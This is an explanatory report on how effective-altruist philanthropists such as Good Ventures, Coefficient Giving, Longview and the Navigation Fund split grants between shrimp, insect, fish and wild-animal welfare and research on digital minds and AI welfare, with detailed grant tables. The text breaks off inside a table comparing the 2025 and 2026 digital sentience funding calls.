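# How philanthropists divide money between animal sentience and digital minds

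## The funders, the recipients and what counts as sentience research

Since about 2020, a small group of foundations and advisers has paid for most of the work on whether insects, shrimp, fish and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can suffer, and on what people should do if so. Most of these funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Donors face the same problem with shrimp and chatbots, because no test settles whether either can feel anything and the numbers involved could be enormous.

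Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Moral patienthood is a broader concept. A moral patient is any being that matters morally for its own sake, and some philosophers hold that a being could qualify without being sentient. "Digital minds" are AI systems that are, or might become, conscious, sentient or otherwise moral patients, and the phrase also names the field that studies them. AI welfare is the part of that field concerned with how people should treat AI systems if those systems have interests. Its nearest animal counterpart is invertebrate welfare, which covers animals without backbones, mainly farmed shrimp and insects, and so excludes fish.

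### The funders

The largest donor in the group is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The foundation has no staff of its own and relies on outside advisers, mainly Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For 2023, Good Ventures reported $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and about $4 million in other areas of interest to the foundation, so the recommended grants made up more than 99 percent of the two combined.

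The Navigation Fund is a private foundation dating from November 2023, with money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, according to *The Navigation Fund*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. It has had programmes on both farm animals and AI, which few of the other funders have had. Its work on digital sentience has moved to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

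Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give more than $1 million a year, recommending grants and running funds that they can pay into, according to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Its main subjects are advanced AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. In 2025 it joined The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures in the Digital Sentience Consortium, a joint call for project proposals, research fellows and people who wanted to change careers. Longview has since opened a Digital Sentience Fund, through which other donors can support good applications that the consortium did not fund. By June 2026 it was inviting applications for grants and fellowships on digital minds, as Media Rights Agenda reported in *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*.

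Macroscopic Ventures, the consortium's third member, was previously called Polaris Ventures. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry on Polaris, it began in Switzerland in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* identifies the Center as "now Macroscopic Ventures". Its wealth was about $45 million in late 2020, about $550 million in September 2021 (mostly in assets it could not easily sell) and around $200 million by July 2022. It was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million, spread over AI welfare, conflict between AI systems, and the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people. In an undated job advertisement, Macroscopic's *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, the organisation expected to deploy up to $100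 million within the year, but that figure combines grants with investments and includes animal welfare, so it does not measure spending on AI welfare either.

Three more groups fund the animal side. The EA Animal Welfare Fund pools donations from many givers and distributes them as grants, which total more than $20 million so far, according to EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund*. The Arthropoda Foundation is far smaller and funds only scientific research on the welfare of insects and their relatives. At its launch, its founders thought they could easily grant about $100,000 a year for the next couple of years, and two or three times as much once the field had grown. Farmed Animal Funders is a network of more than 50 foundations and individuals, each of whom gives at least $250,000 a year to end factory farming. In 2025 the network estimated that its members provide roughly 75 percent of the world's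 philanthropy in that cause. That estimate covers all farmed animals, and most of their advocates work on chickens, pigs and cows.

### Who recommends and who decides

Coefficient Giving's staff investigate opportunities and recommend grants, but separate entities that hold the money award them, a distinction that readers of grant announcements often miss. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such entities: the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient Giving's own public charity and social welfare organisation, and donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors open at a charity and then direct. Most of the staff work for two other bodies that make no grants. The formal separation is weaker at board level, since Tuna chairs the boards of both staff bodies and Moskovitz sits on both.

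For most of its history, Coefficient Giving worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its post *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). As long as the donor and its adviser agreed, outsiders had little reason to care which of them had made a choice.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. The announcement did not list them, but a commenter named the ones they knew of: wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare including farmed shrimp, digital minds, and gene editing. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, called the change "a GV rather than OP decision" and said that his organisation remained open to work in these areas if another donor wanted to pay for it. He added that the farm animal welfare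 budget would stay the same size, and that money from the abandoned strategies would go to other work on farm animals.

The end of Good Ventures' funding for shrimp therefore did not reflect a judgment about shrimp by Open Philanthropy's staff, and it did not mean less money for farm animals as a whole. Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025, when Berger reported that it would again consider recommendations on digital minds. He also mentioned right-of-center AI policy and a couple of smaller areas such as futurism, but not invertebrates.

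The split between adviser and donor also limits what public records show. Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15 percent of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and that its grants database generally left their money out. Since the name changed to Coefficient Giving, each programme has become a fund that several donors can join, and each fund features a selection of its own grants, replacing the central database. A grant's absence from the old database is therefore weak evidence that nobody made it on Open Philanthropy's advice, and the evidence is weaker for later years.

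### The recipients

The main recipients on the animal side are Shrimp Welfare Project, Rethink Priorities and Wild Animal Initiative. Shrimp Welfare Project works to improve the treatment of shrimp and draws on research into the welfare of decapods, the group of crustaceans that includes shrimp, crabs and lobsters. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation. Daniela Waldhorn, who directs its animal welfare work, was lead author of effective altruism's largest early project on invertebrate welfare. Wild Animal Initiative supports academic research on wild animal welfare, partly through its own grants.

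The best-known recipients of funding for digital minds are Eleos AI, which works on AI welfare, and the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University (NYU). Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* names the NYU center as an example of the outreach to AI companies that it wants to support. Researchers there are developing guidance for AI companies and ways to assess their models. Macroscopic Ventures has also funded the NYU work.

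The field has so few specialists that the same people are sometimes both funders and recipients. Waldhorn is one of the Arthropoda Foundation's three founders. Another, Abraham Rowe, co-founded Wild Animal Initiative and was later chief operating officer of Rethink Priorities. The founders cite their expertise as a reason to trust their vetting, but a field this small has few outsiders to check their choices. Regranting can also lead to double counting, as when a foundation gives a dollar to Wild Animal Initiative, which then grants it to a university laboratory.

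### Sentience research, welfare science and welfare campaigns

Sentience research is the study of whether a kind of being can feel. In an example from Longview's fund, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers study whether AI systems satisfy proposed indicators of consciousness, which are features that some theory of consciousness ties to conscious experience. Finding such a feature raises the probability that a system is conscious only to the extent that one trusts the theory. Longview concedes that there is not yet a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is sentient.

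Welfare scientists assume that animals can feel, and they study what makes the animals' lives better or worse. In the discussion after the Arthropoda Foundation's launch, a defender of this research gave the example of killing farmed insects by grinding. Studies have found that grinding often doesn't kill insects at once, though people might have expected it to and so considered it humane. It is therefore important to specify the conditions under which grinding leaves insects mangled but alive. Several facts about insect physiology also suggest that freezing is not humane, though most entomologists think it is.

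A sceptic in the same discussion objected that scientists can time how long an insect takes to freeze but cannot measure how much it hurts. This is a reasonable objection to putting a value on insect pain and comparing it with other uses of money, but it matters much less when choosing between two ways of killing, because a quick death is better than a slow mangling on almost any view on which the insect feels anything.

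Welfare campaigns try to change how people treat animals through pressure on companies, better equipment or new laws. EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund* cites its support for Crustacean Compassion, which won legal recognition of decapod sentience in the United Kingdom. Eight British retailers then committed to stunning shrimp before slaughter. The fund credits the legal change with helping make those commitments possible, though it has an interest in showing that its grants worked. This money paid for advocacy, so the case also shows that readers can tell little about a grant's purpose from the word "sentience" in its description.

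Some grants fit more than one category. In March 2025 the Animal Welfare Fund supported a test of ice slurry as a way to stun shrimp on working farms in India, where the climate is hot and conditions are harder to control than in a laboratory. The study is welfare science because it takes measurements, but it is also a pilot for a slaughter method, done with global certification standards in mind.

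The comparison between animals and AI depends on these distinctions. Much of the money for shrimp and fish pays for campaigns and stunning equipment. Most digital minds money pays for research and for recruiting people, training them and helping them change careers; Longview calls talent its "top bottleneck". To use invented figures, if donors gave $10 million to shrimp, including $1 million for research and training, and $5 million to digital minds, all for research and training, shrimp would receive twice as much in total but a fifth as much for research and training. Advocates for either field could cite whichever comparison supported their case.

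The pattern exists because campaigners need something definite to ask for. Stunning before slaughter is a candidate for shrimp, but nobody has an equally settled request to make on behalf of a language model. This division may not last long. Longview already lists message testing, a book tour and early planning for a think tank among the digital minds projects it would support, and these look more like groundwork for advocacy than research. On the animal side, the Arthropoda Foundation's founders complain that effective altruists put advocacy for insects ahead of research, while one commenter on their launch thought efforts to restrict insect farming were just as short of money.

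### The test that funders apply

Good Ventures and its adviser choose causes by three criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Berger calls a cause important if it substantially affects many individuals, neglected if others, especially other philanthropists, give it little attention relative to its importance, and tractable if there are clear opportunities to support progress. His example from global health is lead poisoning, which received less than one two-hundredth of the philanthropic and aid money that went to malaria, although its estimated death toll was higher.

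Neglect alone does not justify a grant. Berger writes that a near absence of funding can be a sign of great promise but also of great uncertainty, and the money may be missing because nobody has found a good way to spend it. Whether an area counts as neglected also depends on how broadly it is defined. Insect welfare science can have very little funding while farm animal welfare as a whole has dozens of committed donors.

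### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- **Late 2020:** The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, holds about $45 million.
- **November 2023:** The Navigation Fund begins.
- **31 May 2024:** The NYU program on mind, ethics and policy announces a $6 million endowment on the EA Forum.
- **June 2024:** Good Ventures announces its exit from several sub-causes.
- **July 2025:** Applications to the Digital Sentience Consortium close.
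- **October 2025:** Good Ventures reopens to recommendations on digital minds.
- **18 November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- **By June 2026:** Longview Philanthropy invites applications for digital minds grants and fellowships.

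## Grant records for insects, shrimp and fish

In June 2024, the month Good Ventures announced its exit, Eevee (2024) posted *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?* on the EA Forum, naming five groups. The user MHR replied the next day with a list of grants from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds. MHR found none for the Insect Institute or the Arthropoda Foundation. The other three groups, Shrimp Welfare Project, Crustacean Compassion and Aquatic Life Institute, had received about $4.8 million from Open Philanthropy and, by MHR's count, about $1.1 million from EA Funds.

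### Shrimp, crabs and lobsters

Open Philanthropy made two grants to Shrimp Welfare Project. The first was $300,000 in September 2022, when the charity, which worked with shrimp farmers and buyers, was new, according to Open Philanthropy's *Shrimp Welfare Project General Support*. The second, awarded in November 2023, was $2 million over two years. It paid for stunners at major producers, lower stocking densities on South Asian farms and efforts to raise industry awareness of shrimp welfare, according to Good Ventures' *Shrimp Welfare Project — General Support (2023)*.

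MHR's list probably counts two of the smaller grants twice. It has two identical $45,000 grants from EA Funds to Shrimp Welfare Project in early 2022, and two identical $80,000 grants to Aquatic Life Institute in the same quarter. *March - April 2022*, by Greig, Beck and colleagues, reports only one grant to each group in that round of the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Aquatic Life Institute did get another $80,000 in July, which MHR lists separately. Without the two duplicates, EA Funds' total for the three groups falls to just under $1 million.

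The records also differ slightly on amounts and dates. MHR lists a $210,000 grant to Shrimp Welfare Project in late 2022, while Zhang, Greig and colleagues, in *May 2022 to March 2024*, give the amount as $220,638 and the date as January 2023. They also report that a $130,000 grant from December 2023 bought two electrical stunners, each meant to stun at least 1,400 tonnes of shrimp a year, or roughly 100 million animals.

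Crustacean Compassion, which lobbies for crabs, lobsters and shrimp in Britain, received $786,830 from Open Philanthropy in February 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Crustacean Compassion — General Support (2023)*, a copy of Open Philanthropy's entry, lists a second grant from January 2023, worth £700,000 (about $864,000) over two years. The charity had more money from Open Philanthropy before late 2023 than Shrimp Welfare Project did, although people farm far more shrimp than Britain catches or imports.

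### Insects

Insect grants are smaller, and most of the visible ones come from the Animal Welfare Fund. In spring 2022 it gave $100,000 to a group temporarily named the Insect Welfare Project to slow the growth of insect farming through lobbying and through campaigns aimed at investors and producers. The advocacy organisation Eurogroup for Animals received $96,000 in the same round to oppose looser European Union rules on insect farms, and $68,681 in December 2022 for longer-term planning.

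The fund's scientific grants went mainly to Rethink Priorities, including $64,000 for Meghan Barrett's research on the welfare of black soldier flies, which farmers raise by the hundreds of billions, and later $295,600 for a year of research on insects and decapods. The University of Wisconsin–Madison received $79,668 for a two-year project to develop a welfare audit for black soldier fly larvae. Zhang and colleagues say that well-scoped insect welfare grants are rare, so a lack of good proposals may have limited the total as much as a lack of money did.

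According to EA Funds' *January to March 2025*, the fund gave the Arthropoda Foundation $102,500 in early 2025 for academic research on insect welfare that nobody else would pay for. That is about what the foundation's founders had thought they could easily grant in a year. They said a master's student in the United States often costs less than $35,000 a year, so the grant would support about three students for a year.

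### Fish

Good Ventures' exit did not cover fish, and fish grants continued afterward. In February 2025, Fish Welfare Initiative received $650,000 over two years, mainly for work on Indian farms. Open Philanthropy's largest fish grant in these lists was about $1.7 million to Eurogroup for Animals over three years from October 2023. Eurogroup was to lobby the European Union, help its own member groups and push companies for reforms, according to Longterm Wiki's *Eurogroup for Animals — Fish Welfare (2024)*. The Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies fish farms, received $525,000 to write welfare standards into its sustainability scheme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Aquaculture Stewardship Council — Welfare Standards*.

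Most research funding for fish goes to work on slaughter. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy gave The Center for Responsible Seafood $625,000 to study three farmed species and develop a better test of whether a stunning method is humane, according to Good Ventures' *The Center for Responsible Seafood — Fish Welfare Research and Promotion*. The center's researchers had relied on ambiguous behaviour, such as whether a fish still moved. They switched to EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain, and found that some producers' stunning did not work reliably across species and conditions.

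Coefficient Giving has since added $1.1 million over two years for work on pressure waves and on lasers that a machine-vision system aims at each fish, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *A $1.1M grant from Coefficient Giving advances animal welfare research*. EEG recordings could also help sentience research, but this project counts as welfare science because the researchers want to know when a fish stops feeling.

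In February, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it would spend about $7 million on technology to reduce the suffering of fish at capture and slaughter. That is slightly more than the $6.9 million total of its earlier grants for fish and general aquatic work listed below. According to its *Request for Proposals*, only salmon, about 0.5 percent of farmed fish, are reliably stunned before slaughter, and wild-caught fish usually die of asphyxiation. Coefficient Giving particularly wants devices that would work on fishing boats with little power or space, and for small fish caught in large numbers. The $7 million is still planned spending, as applications closed in July 2026 and the last decisions are due by the end of December.

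In 2025, Farmed Animal Funders brought a group of donors together as the Aquatic Animal Funding Circle. After six months of joint study, the donors and their partners gave more than $1.5 million, according to *Beneath the Surface* (Sigle, 2025). Sigle counts nine recipients but lists ten. The work includes shrimp campaigns aimed at European retailers, a cheaper stunner from Shrimp Welfare Project, training for farmers in Southeast Asia, and bills to ban octopus farming before it grows. Two of the grants are listed under evidence: Rethink Priorities was to work out what campaigners should ask for once shrimp stunning is common, and Catch Welfare Platform was to write guidelines for wild catches and build a prototype stunner for crabs and lobsters. Sigle does not give the size of each grant, so it is unclear how much went to fish and how much to shrimp.

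### Wild animals

This section includes grants for wild animal welfare because most wild animals are invertebrates or small fish, and because Good Ventures stopped funding that field when it stopped funding work on shrimp. In June 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Wild Animal Initiative $3.5 million over two years for academic projects in welfare biology, the study of how well wild animals' lives go.

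Open Philanthropy and Wild Animal Initiative report different amounts for the next award. Open Philanthropy's *Wild Animal Initiative Academic Field Building* lists $2.5 million for regrants and fellowships, while Wild Animal Initiative (2023) announced $6 million for its grants programme and general operations. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy recorded the other $3.5 million, for operations, in a separate entry. The $6 million fits the charity's later statement that Open Philanthropy was paying it $2 million a year until June 2026.

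Little of this money goes directly to invertebrate research. Wild Animal Initiative's grants programme has allocated about $4.9 million to studies of vertebrates, including fish, and $0.46 million to studies of invertebrates. Some of its other projects develop methods that would work for either, such as ways of modelling welfare, so insects may benefit from more than the $0.46 million.

New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program received $300,000 in August 2022 and $200,000 in July 2024. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* calls the second an "exit grant", meaning a last payment to help the recipient adjust.

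### Research on whether the animals can feel

The two grants closest to sentience research both went from Open Philanthropy to Rethink Priorities. In March 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $315,500 over two years for work on moral patienthood and moral weight, which is how much one being's welfare counts compared with another's. It hoped the results would help it choose among farm animal grants and among causes, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research*. In September 2022, it added $468,004 over two years for research on "animal welfare and sentience", especially in poorly understood species. That money helped academics publish papers and build a network, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Animal Welfare Research*.

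The first award also covered moral weight and the second also covered welfare, so their combined $784,000 is a high estimate of the funding for sentience research alone among grants with a stated purpose.

### The grants added up

"Campaigns" below includes equipment, certification standards and work with farmers. "Wild science" and "farmed science" mean welfare science and efforts to build that field. Fisheries count as farmed. AWF is the EA Animal Welfare Fund.

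| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount ($) | Term | Kind of work | Where listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Crustacean Compassion | Feb 2021 | 786,830 | – | Campaigns | Eevee |
| Open Philanthropy | Crustacean Compassion | Jan 2023 | 863,595 | 2 years | Campaigns | Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Shrimp Welfare Project | Sep 2022 | 300,000 | – | Campaigns | Open Philanthropy |
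| Open Philanthropy | Shrimp Welfare Project | Nov 2023 | 2,000,000 | 2 years | Campaigns | Good Ventures |
| Open Philanthropy | Dyrevernalliansen (Norway), fish | Jun 2021 | 300,000 | 2 years | Campaigns | Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Dyrevernalliansen, fish | About 2024 | 333,554 | 2 years | Campaigns | Open Philanthropy |
| Open Philanthropy | Aquaculture Stewardship Council | Apr 2023 | 525,000 | 2 years | Campaigns | Open Philanthropy |
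| Open Philanthropy | Eurogroup for Animals, fish | Oct 2023 | 1,736,622 | 3 years | Campaigns | Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Aquatic Life Institute, four grants | Jun 2022–Nov 2024 | 914,420 | Last: 2 years | Campaigns | Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Centre for Aquaculture Progress | Jul 2024 | 150,000 | – | Campaigns | Longterm Wiki |
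| Open Philanthropy | fair-fish | Dec 2024 | 518,430 | 2 years | Campaigns, some research | Longterm Wiki |
| Open Philanthropy | Fish Welfare Initiative | Feb 2025 | 650,000 | 2 years | Campaigns | Longterm Wiki |
| AWF | Shrimp Welfare Project, three grants | 2022–23 | 395,638 | – | Campaigns | Greig and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| AWF | Aquatic Life Institute, five grants | 2022–25 | 670,000 | Mostly 1 year | Campaigns | Greig and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, EA Funds, EA Funds |
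| AWF | Crustacean Compassion, four grants | 2022–25 | 286,644 | Last: 2 years | Campaigns | Zhang and colleagues, EA Funds |
| AWF | Animal Law Italia and FAADA, decapods | 2022 | 198,247 | – | Campaigns | Greig and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| AWF | Insect Welfare Project and Eurogroup, insect farming | 2022 | 264,681 | – | Campaigns | Greig and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
| AWF | 22 smaller grants, mostly for fish | 2022–25 | 1,215,191 | Varies | Mostly campaigns | Greig and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, EA Funds |
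| Aquatic Animal Funding Circle | Nine groups | 2025 | Over 1,500,000 | – | Mostly campaigns | Sigle |
| Open Philanthropy | Wild Animal Initiative | Jun 2021 | 3,500,000 | 2 years | Wild science | Good Ventures |
| Open Philanthropy | Wild Animal Initiative | 2023 | 6,000,000 | 3 years | Wild science | Wild Animal Initiative |
| Open Philanthropy | New York University, two grants | Aug 2022, Jul 2024 | 500,000 | – | Wild science | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
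| AWF | Wild Animal Initiative, three grants | 2022–25 | 916,667 | – | Wild science | Greig and colleagues, EA Funds, EA Funds |
| AWF | Rethink Priorities, wild animals | Jun 2024 | 253,388 | – | Wild science | EA Funds |
| Open Philanthropy | The Center for Responsible Seafood | Apr 2022 | 625,000 | 2.5 years | Farmed science | Good Ventures |
| Coefficient Giving | The Center for Responsible Seafood | After Nov 2025 | 1,100,000 | 2 years | Farmed science | Global Seafood Alliance |
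| Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities, network led by Barrett | Feb 2023 | 268,684 | – | Farmed science | Longterm Wiki |
| AWF | Rethink Priorities, four grants | 2022–25 | 824,278 | Mostly 1 year | Farmed science | Greig and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, EA Funds |
| AWF | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Feb 2024 | 79,668 | 2 years | Farmed science | Zhang and colleagues |
| AWF | Arthropoda Foundation | Early 2025 | 102,500 | – | Farmed science | EA Funds |
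| AWF | The Center for Responsible Seafood, shrimp | Mar 2025 | 117,000 | – | Farmed science | EA Funds |
| Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities | Mar 2021 | 315,500 | 2 years | Sentience and moral weight | Good Ventures |
| Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities | Sep 2022 | 468,004 | 2 years | Sentience and welfare | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $28.7 million. That figure includes Animal Welfare Fund grants only from March 2022 onward, leaves out the fund's grants from the last quarter of 2024, and may count some grants twice, under both the Funding Circle and its partners.

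| Kind of work | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare campaigns | $13.6 million | 47% |
| Welfare science, wild animals | $11.2 million | 39% |
| Welfare science, farmed and fished animals | $3.1 million | 11% |
| Sentience research, broadly counted | $0.8 million | 3% |

The 3 percent share for sentience research is uncertain, but probably not by much. Another $6.6 million went to mixed awards that do not fit any row. If a tenth of that had paid for sentience research, the share would rise to only about 4 percent. Excluding grants for wild animals changes the breakdown more, and campaigns then receive 78 percent of the money.

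In 2024 Open Philanthropy made a $12.38 million grant to Mercy For Animals, a farmed animal advocacy group, for corporate campaigns. Its grant list also includes the $200,000 for New York University and the $150,000 for fish welfare at the Centre for Aquaculture Progress. The Mercy For Animals grant was nearly as large as all the campaign grants above combined, which came from several funders over about five years, and about 16 times the sum for sentience research. The list does not give the lengths of grants, so the yearly amount is unknown. Even so, a modest shift within conventional farm animal funding could have replaced everything Open Philanthropy had been giving to shrimp.

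### Who replaced Good Ventures' money

The Navigation Fund made the broadest promise, a non-binding commitment to maintain funding through 2026 for every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer support, according to Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. For Wild Animal Initiative, this meant about $1 million, enough to replace Open Philanthropy's $2 million a year for six months after that grant ended in June 2026. For New York University's programme, it meant another year and a half of funding at about $200,000 a year. The Navigation Fund also committed to sustaining Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding.

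This replaced nearly all the lost funding for the groups it covered, but only until the end of 2026. The fund planned to decide late that year whether to continue for another year. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy's support to grow, and it knew of no other interested donor able to give $3 million or more a year. It thought it would probably have to cut its budget from about $4 million to about $2.4 million, mostly by reducing its grants to academics by 50 to 80 percent while keeping most or all of its staff. Groups without Open Philanthropy money for this work, such as Animal Ethics, received nothing under the arrangement.

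The position of the shrimp groups is harder to establish. The Navigation Fund did not publish a list of recipients, apparently because at least one charity feared bad publicity. Shrimp Welfare Project and Crustacean Compassion both fit the description because they have received repeated grants for work on invertebrates, but the grant amounts are not public.

In early 2025, the Animal Welfare Fund put $308,500 into invertebrate work and persuaded other funders to add $195,000. EA Funds' *April to June 2025* includes private grants of $100,000 for shrimp and $20,000 for invertebrates. It also includes $300,000 for Wild Animal Initiative, which the fund justified partly by Open Philanthropy's exit. Later in the year, the fund gave Rethink Priorities $214,678 to lead its work on insects, shrimp and wild animals, according to EA Funds' *July to December 2025*. The fund also recommended that a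 partner give $148,000 to the International Council for Animal Welfare for shrimp campaigns.

Including its other shrimp and decapod grants, the Animal Welfare Fund gave or arranged roughly $1.2 million for invertebrates in 2025. It had already been giving about $0.6 million a year before Open Philanthropy's exit, so only about $0.6 million was new. That is less than half of what Shrimp Welfare Project and Crustacean Compassion stood to lose, since Open Philanthropy's grants to them were worth about $1.4 million a year in 2024. The Navigation Fund and the Funding Circle may have made up the rest.

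Replacement funding can be uneven. Open Philanthropy had been paying Crustacean Compassion about $432,000 a year. The Animal Welfare Fund's grant to the charity in late 2025 was $137,000 over two years, less than a sixth as much annually. The charity also received a share of the Funding Circle's money.

### What the grant lists leave out

Private giving is the biggest gap in these records. From May 2022 to March 2024, 16 recipients of Animal Welfare Fund grants asked that their grants not be reported publicly. They received $1.07 million, or 15 percent of what the fund recommended. The fund now reports such grants without naming the recipients, because publicity can expose a group to government harassment or spoil its relations with the companies it is trying to persuade. Members of Farmed Animal Funders also give outside shared funding rounds, and the total excludes that money.

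Unrestricted and mixed grants cause a different problem, because they can't be assigned to one group of animals. Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $2.1 million across programmes that ranged from animal welfare to surveys and AI policy, according to its *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024*. It also gave the organisation about $3 million for farm animal research without dividing the sum by species. The records give different totals for that research. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Farm Animal Welfare Research Support 2023* lists four grants totalling $3,253,550, while Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* lists three totalling $3,073,550 and gives the amount as $2,883,550 elsewhere in the same entry.

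The remaining mixed award, $1.25 million over three years, went to the Welfare Footprint Project, which models how reforms change animals' lives. The project was to extend its methods to new species, probably including aquatic ones. The award was a contract, not a grant, and Open Philanthropy does not usually publish contracts, as Longterm Wiki's *Welfare Footprint Project — Research on Animal Welfare Reforms (2023)* explains. Other research it contracted for could therefore be missing from the grant records.

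Multi-year grants distort yearly totals. Open Philanthropy awarded Wild Animal Initiative's $6 million in 2023, so a chart of new grants would show it giving the group nothing in 2025, when it was still paying $2 million a year. A reader of that chart would think the funding ended two years earlier than it did.

Universities and governments also pay for relevant science through salaries, laboratories and research grants. A London School of Economics report found strong evidence of sentience in crabs and lobsters, and Greig and colleagues cited it when they funded a Spanish campaign for stunning, but these lists don't include the cost of producing it. The 3 percent for sentience research covers only what this group of philanthropists spent, and worldwide spending on the question could be several times larger.

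## Grant records for digital minds

Public records include about $6.8 million in grants that went at least partly to digital minds, and $6 million of that is a single endowment for a center that also studies animals. The field's main funders have published few of their other grants, so the main difficulty is working out how much they gave, whereas for shrimp and fish it was sorting dozens of grants by purpose.

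### Funding before 2024

Some work on digital minds had philanthropic support before 2024, but the amounts are hard to find. New York University's program on mind, ethics and policy started in autumn 2022 and covered both animals and AI. The EA Forum's entry on Macroscopic Ventures lists the program as a past grantee without a date or an amount, so it may refer to an early grant or only to Macroscopic's later gift to the endowment. Good Ventures probably funded work on digital minds too, since a commenter named it among the areas Good Ventures left in June 2024. But the exit is poor evidence of how much it had been spending, because a funder can leave an area where it has made hardly any grants.

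Other early grants were made under different headings. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering in the long-term future, runs a small grant fund. According to Granted AI, a website that compiles grant listings, the fund paid £26,000 in January 2023 for research connecting current work on groups of AI systems to "s-risk scenarios", meaning futures with suffering on an enormous scale. Some of those scenarios involve digital minds, so a broad count of digital minds grants might include this one. The fund's £18,000 grant (about $23,000) on digital minds in December 2024 more clearly belongs in the count. The same list includes a student whose first name is Eleos, so search results for grants to Eleos AI need checking by hand.

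### Eleos AI

The best financial record in the field is Eleos AI's first tax return. Eleos formed in 2024 and received $762,000 in contributions that year, plus $250 in other income, according to Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of American charities. It spent $299,995, about 84 percent of it on pay and benefits, and had $462,255 left at the end of the year. Donors gave Eleos about two and a half times what it spent, so measuring the field by donations makes it look that much larger than measuring it by spending. Because Eleos started during 2024, its spending may cover less than twelve months.

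The names of Eleos's donors are not public. American charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but can withhold the names from everyone else. The public copy of Eleos's return shows "restricted" in place of each name and amount.

In the schedule of its return that tests whether a charity has broad public support, Eleos entered its $762,000 twice, once as gifts and once as receipts from its activities. The schedule's total is therefore $1,524,000, double what Eleos received, and using it would overstate the field's funding.

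Siviq has no return for 2025. Eleos signed its first return in November 2025, so the next may appear around November 2026 and will probably report much larger sums. In 2026, Eleos advertised research posts at $201,634 to $428,982 a year in its job listing *Research Scientist*. One salary at the top of that range would exceed Eleos's total spending in 2024.

The Digital Minds Newsletter listed four senior members of Eleos's staff in a mid-2026 issue and reported that Eleos was hiring research scientists and a head of operations. If that came to seven people at $200,000 each, the payroll would be $1.4 million a year, and the money left over from 2024 would cover about four months. This is a rough guess, but an organisation hiring on that scale has almost certainly found substantial new donations since its first return.

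### The Digital Sentience Consortium

Zach Freitas-Groff, Longview's AI programme officer, announced the consortium on 28 May 2025 in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, which he posted under the username zdgroff. The Digital Minds Newsletter called it the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

The consortium offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing careers, and grants for applied work. The research fellowships were mainly for people with doctorates in computer science, neuroscience or another technical field, though exceptional legal scholars and social scientists could also apply. Applicants described possible research, but the funders used these descriptions to assess the applicants and did not commit to particular projects, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.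 Even a full list of fellows would therefore not reliably show how the money was split between sentience research and, say, law.

The applied grants could pay for new organisations, mentoring schemes, or posts at existing AI organisations and institutions. Longview also said it might give new organisations free operational help, which would not appear in grant totals.

The number of awards and the total paid are not public, and Longview offers information about its grantees only on request. Some awards clearly went ahead, because Will and colleagues reported that Future Impact Group, which runs research fellowships, was supporting digital sentience fellows in mid-2026. The total cost depends heavily on the number of awards. Ten two-year fellows at universities, paid at the middle of the advertised range, would cost about $1.7 million in salaries and research budgets.

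The only total that Longview has published is for proposals that it had vetted and considered ready to start, but that the consortium had not funded when the round closed. These came to about $2.5 million. They should not be counted as grants, although donors may since have paid for some of the projects through Longview's Digital Sentience Fund. The total also doesn't show the size of the consortium's budget.

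### Longview's call in 2026

Longview ran a second round in 2026 and extended its deadline by two weeks. Its terms were more generous than the consortium's, with a top salary for research fellows that was a fifth higher.

| | Consortium, 2025 | Longview's call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funders named | Longview, The Navigation Fund, Macroscopic | Longview |
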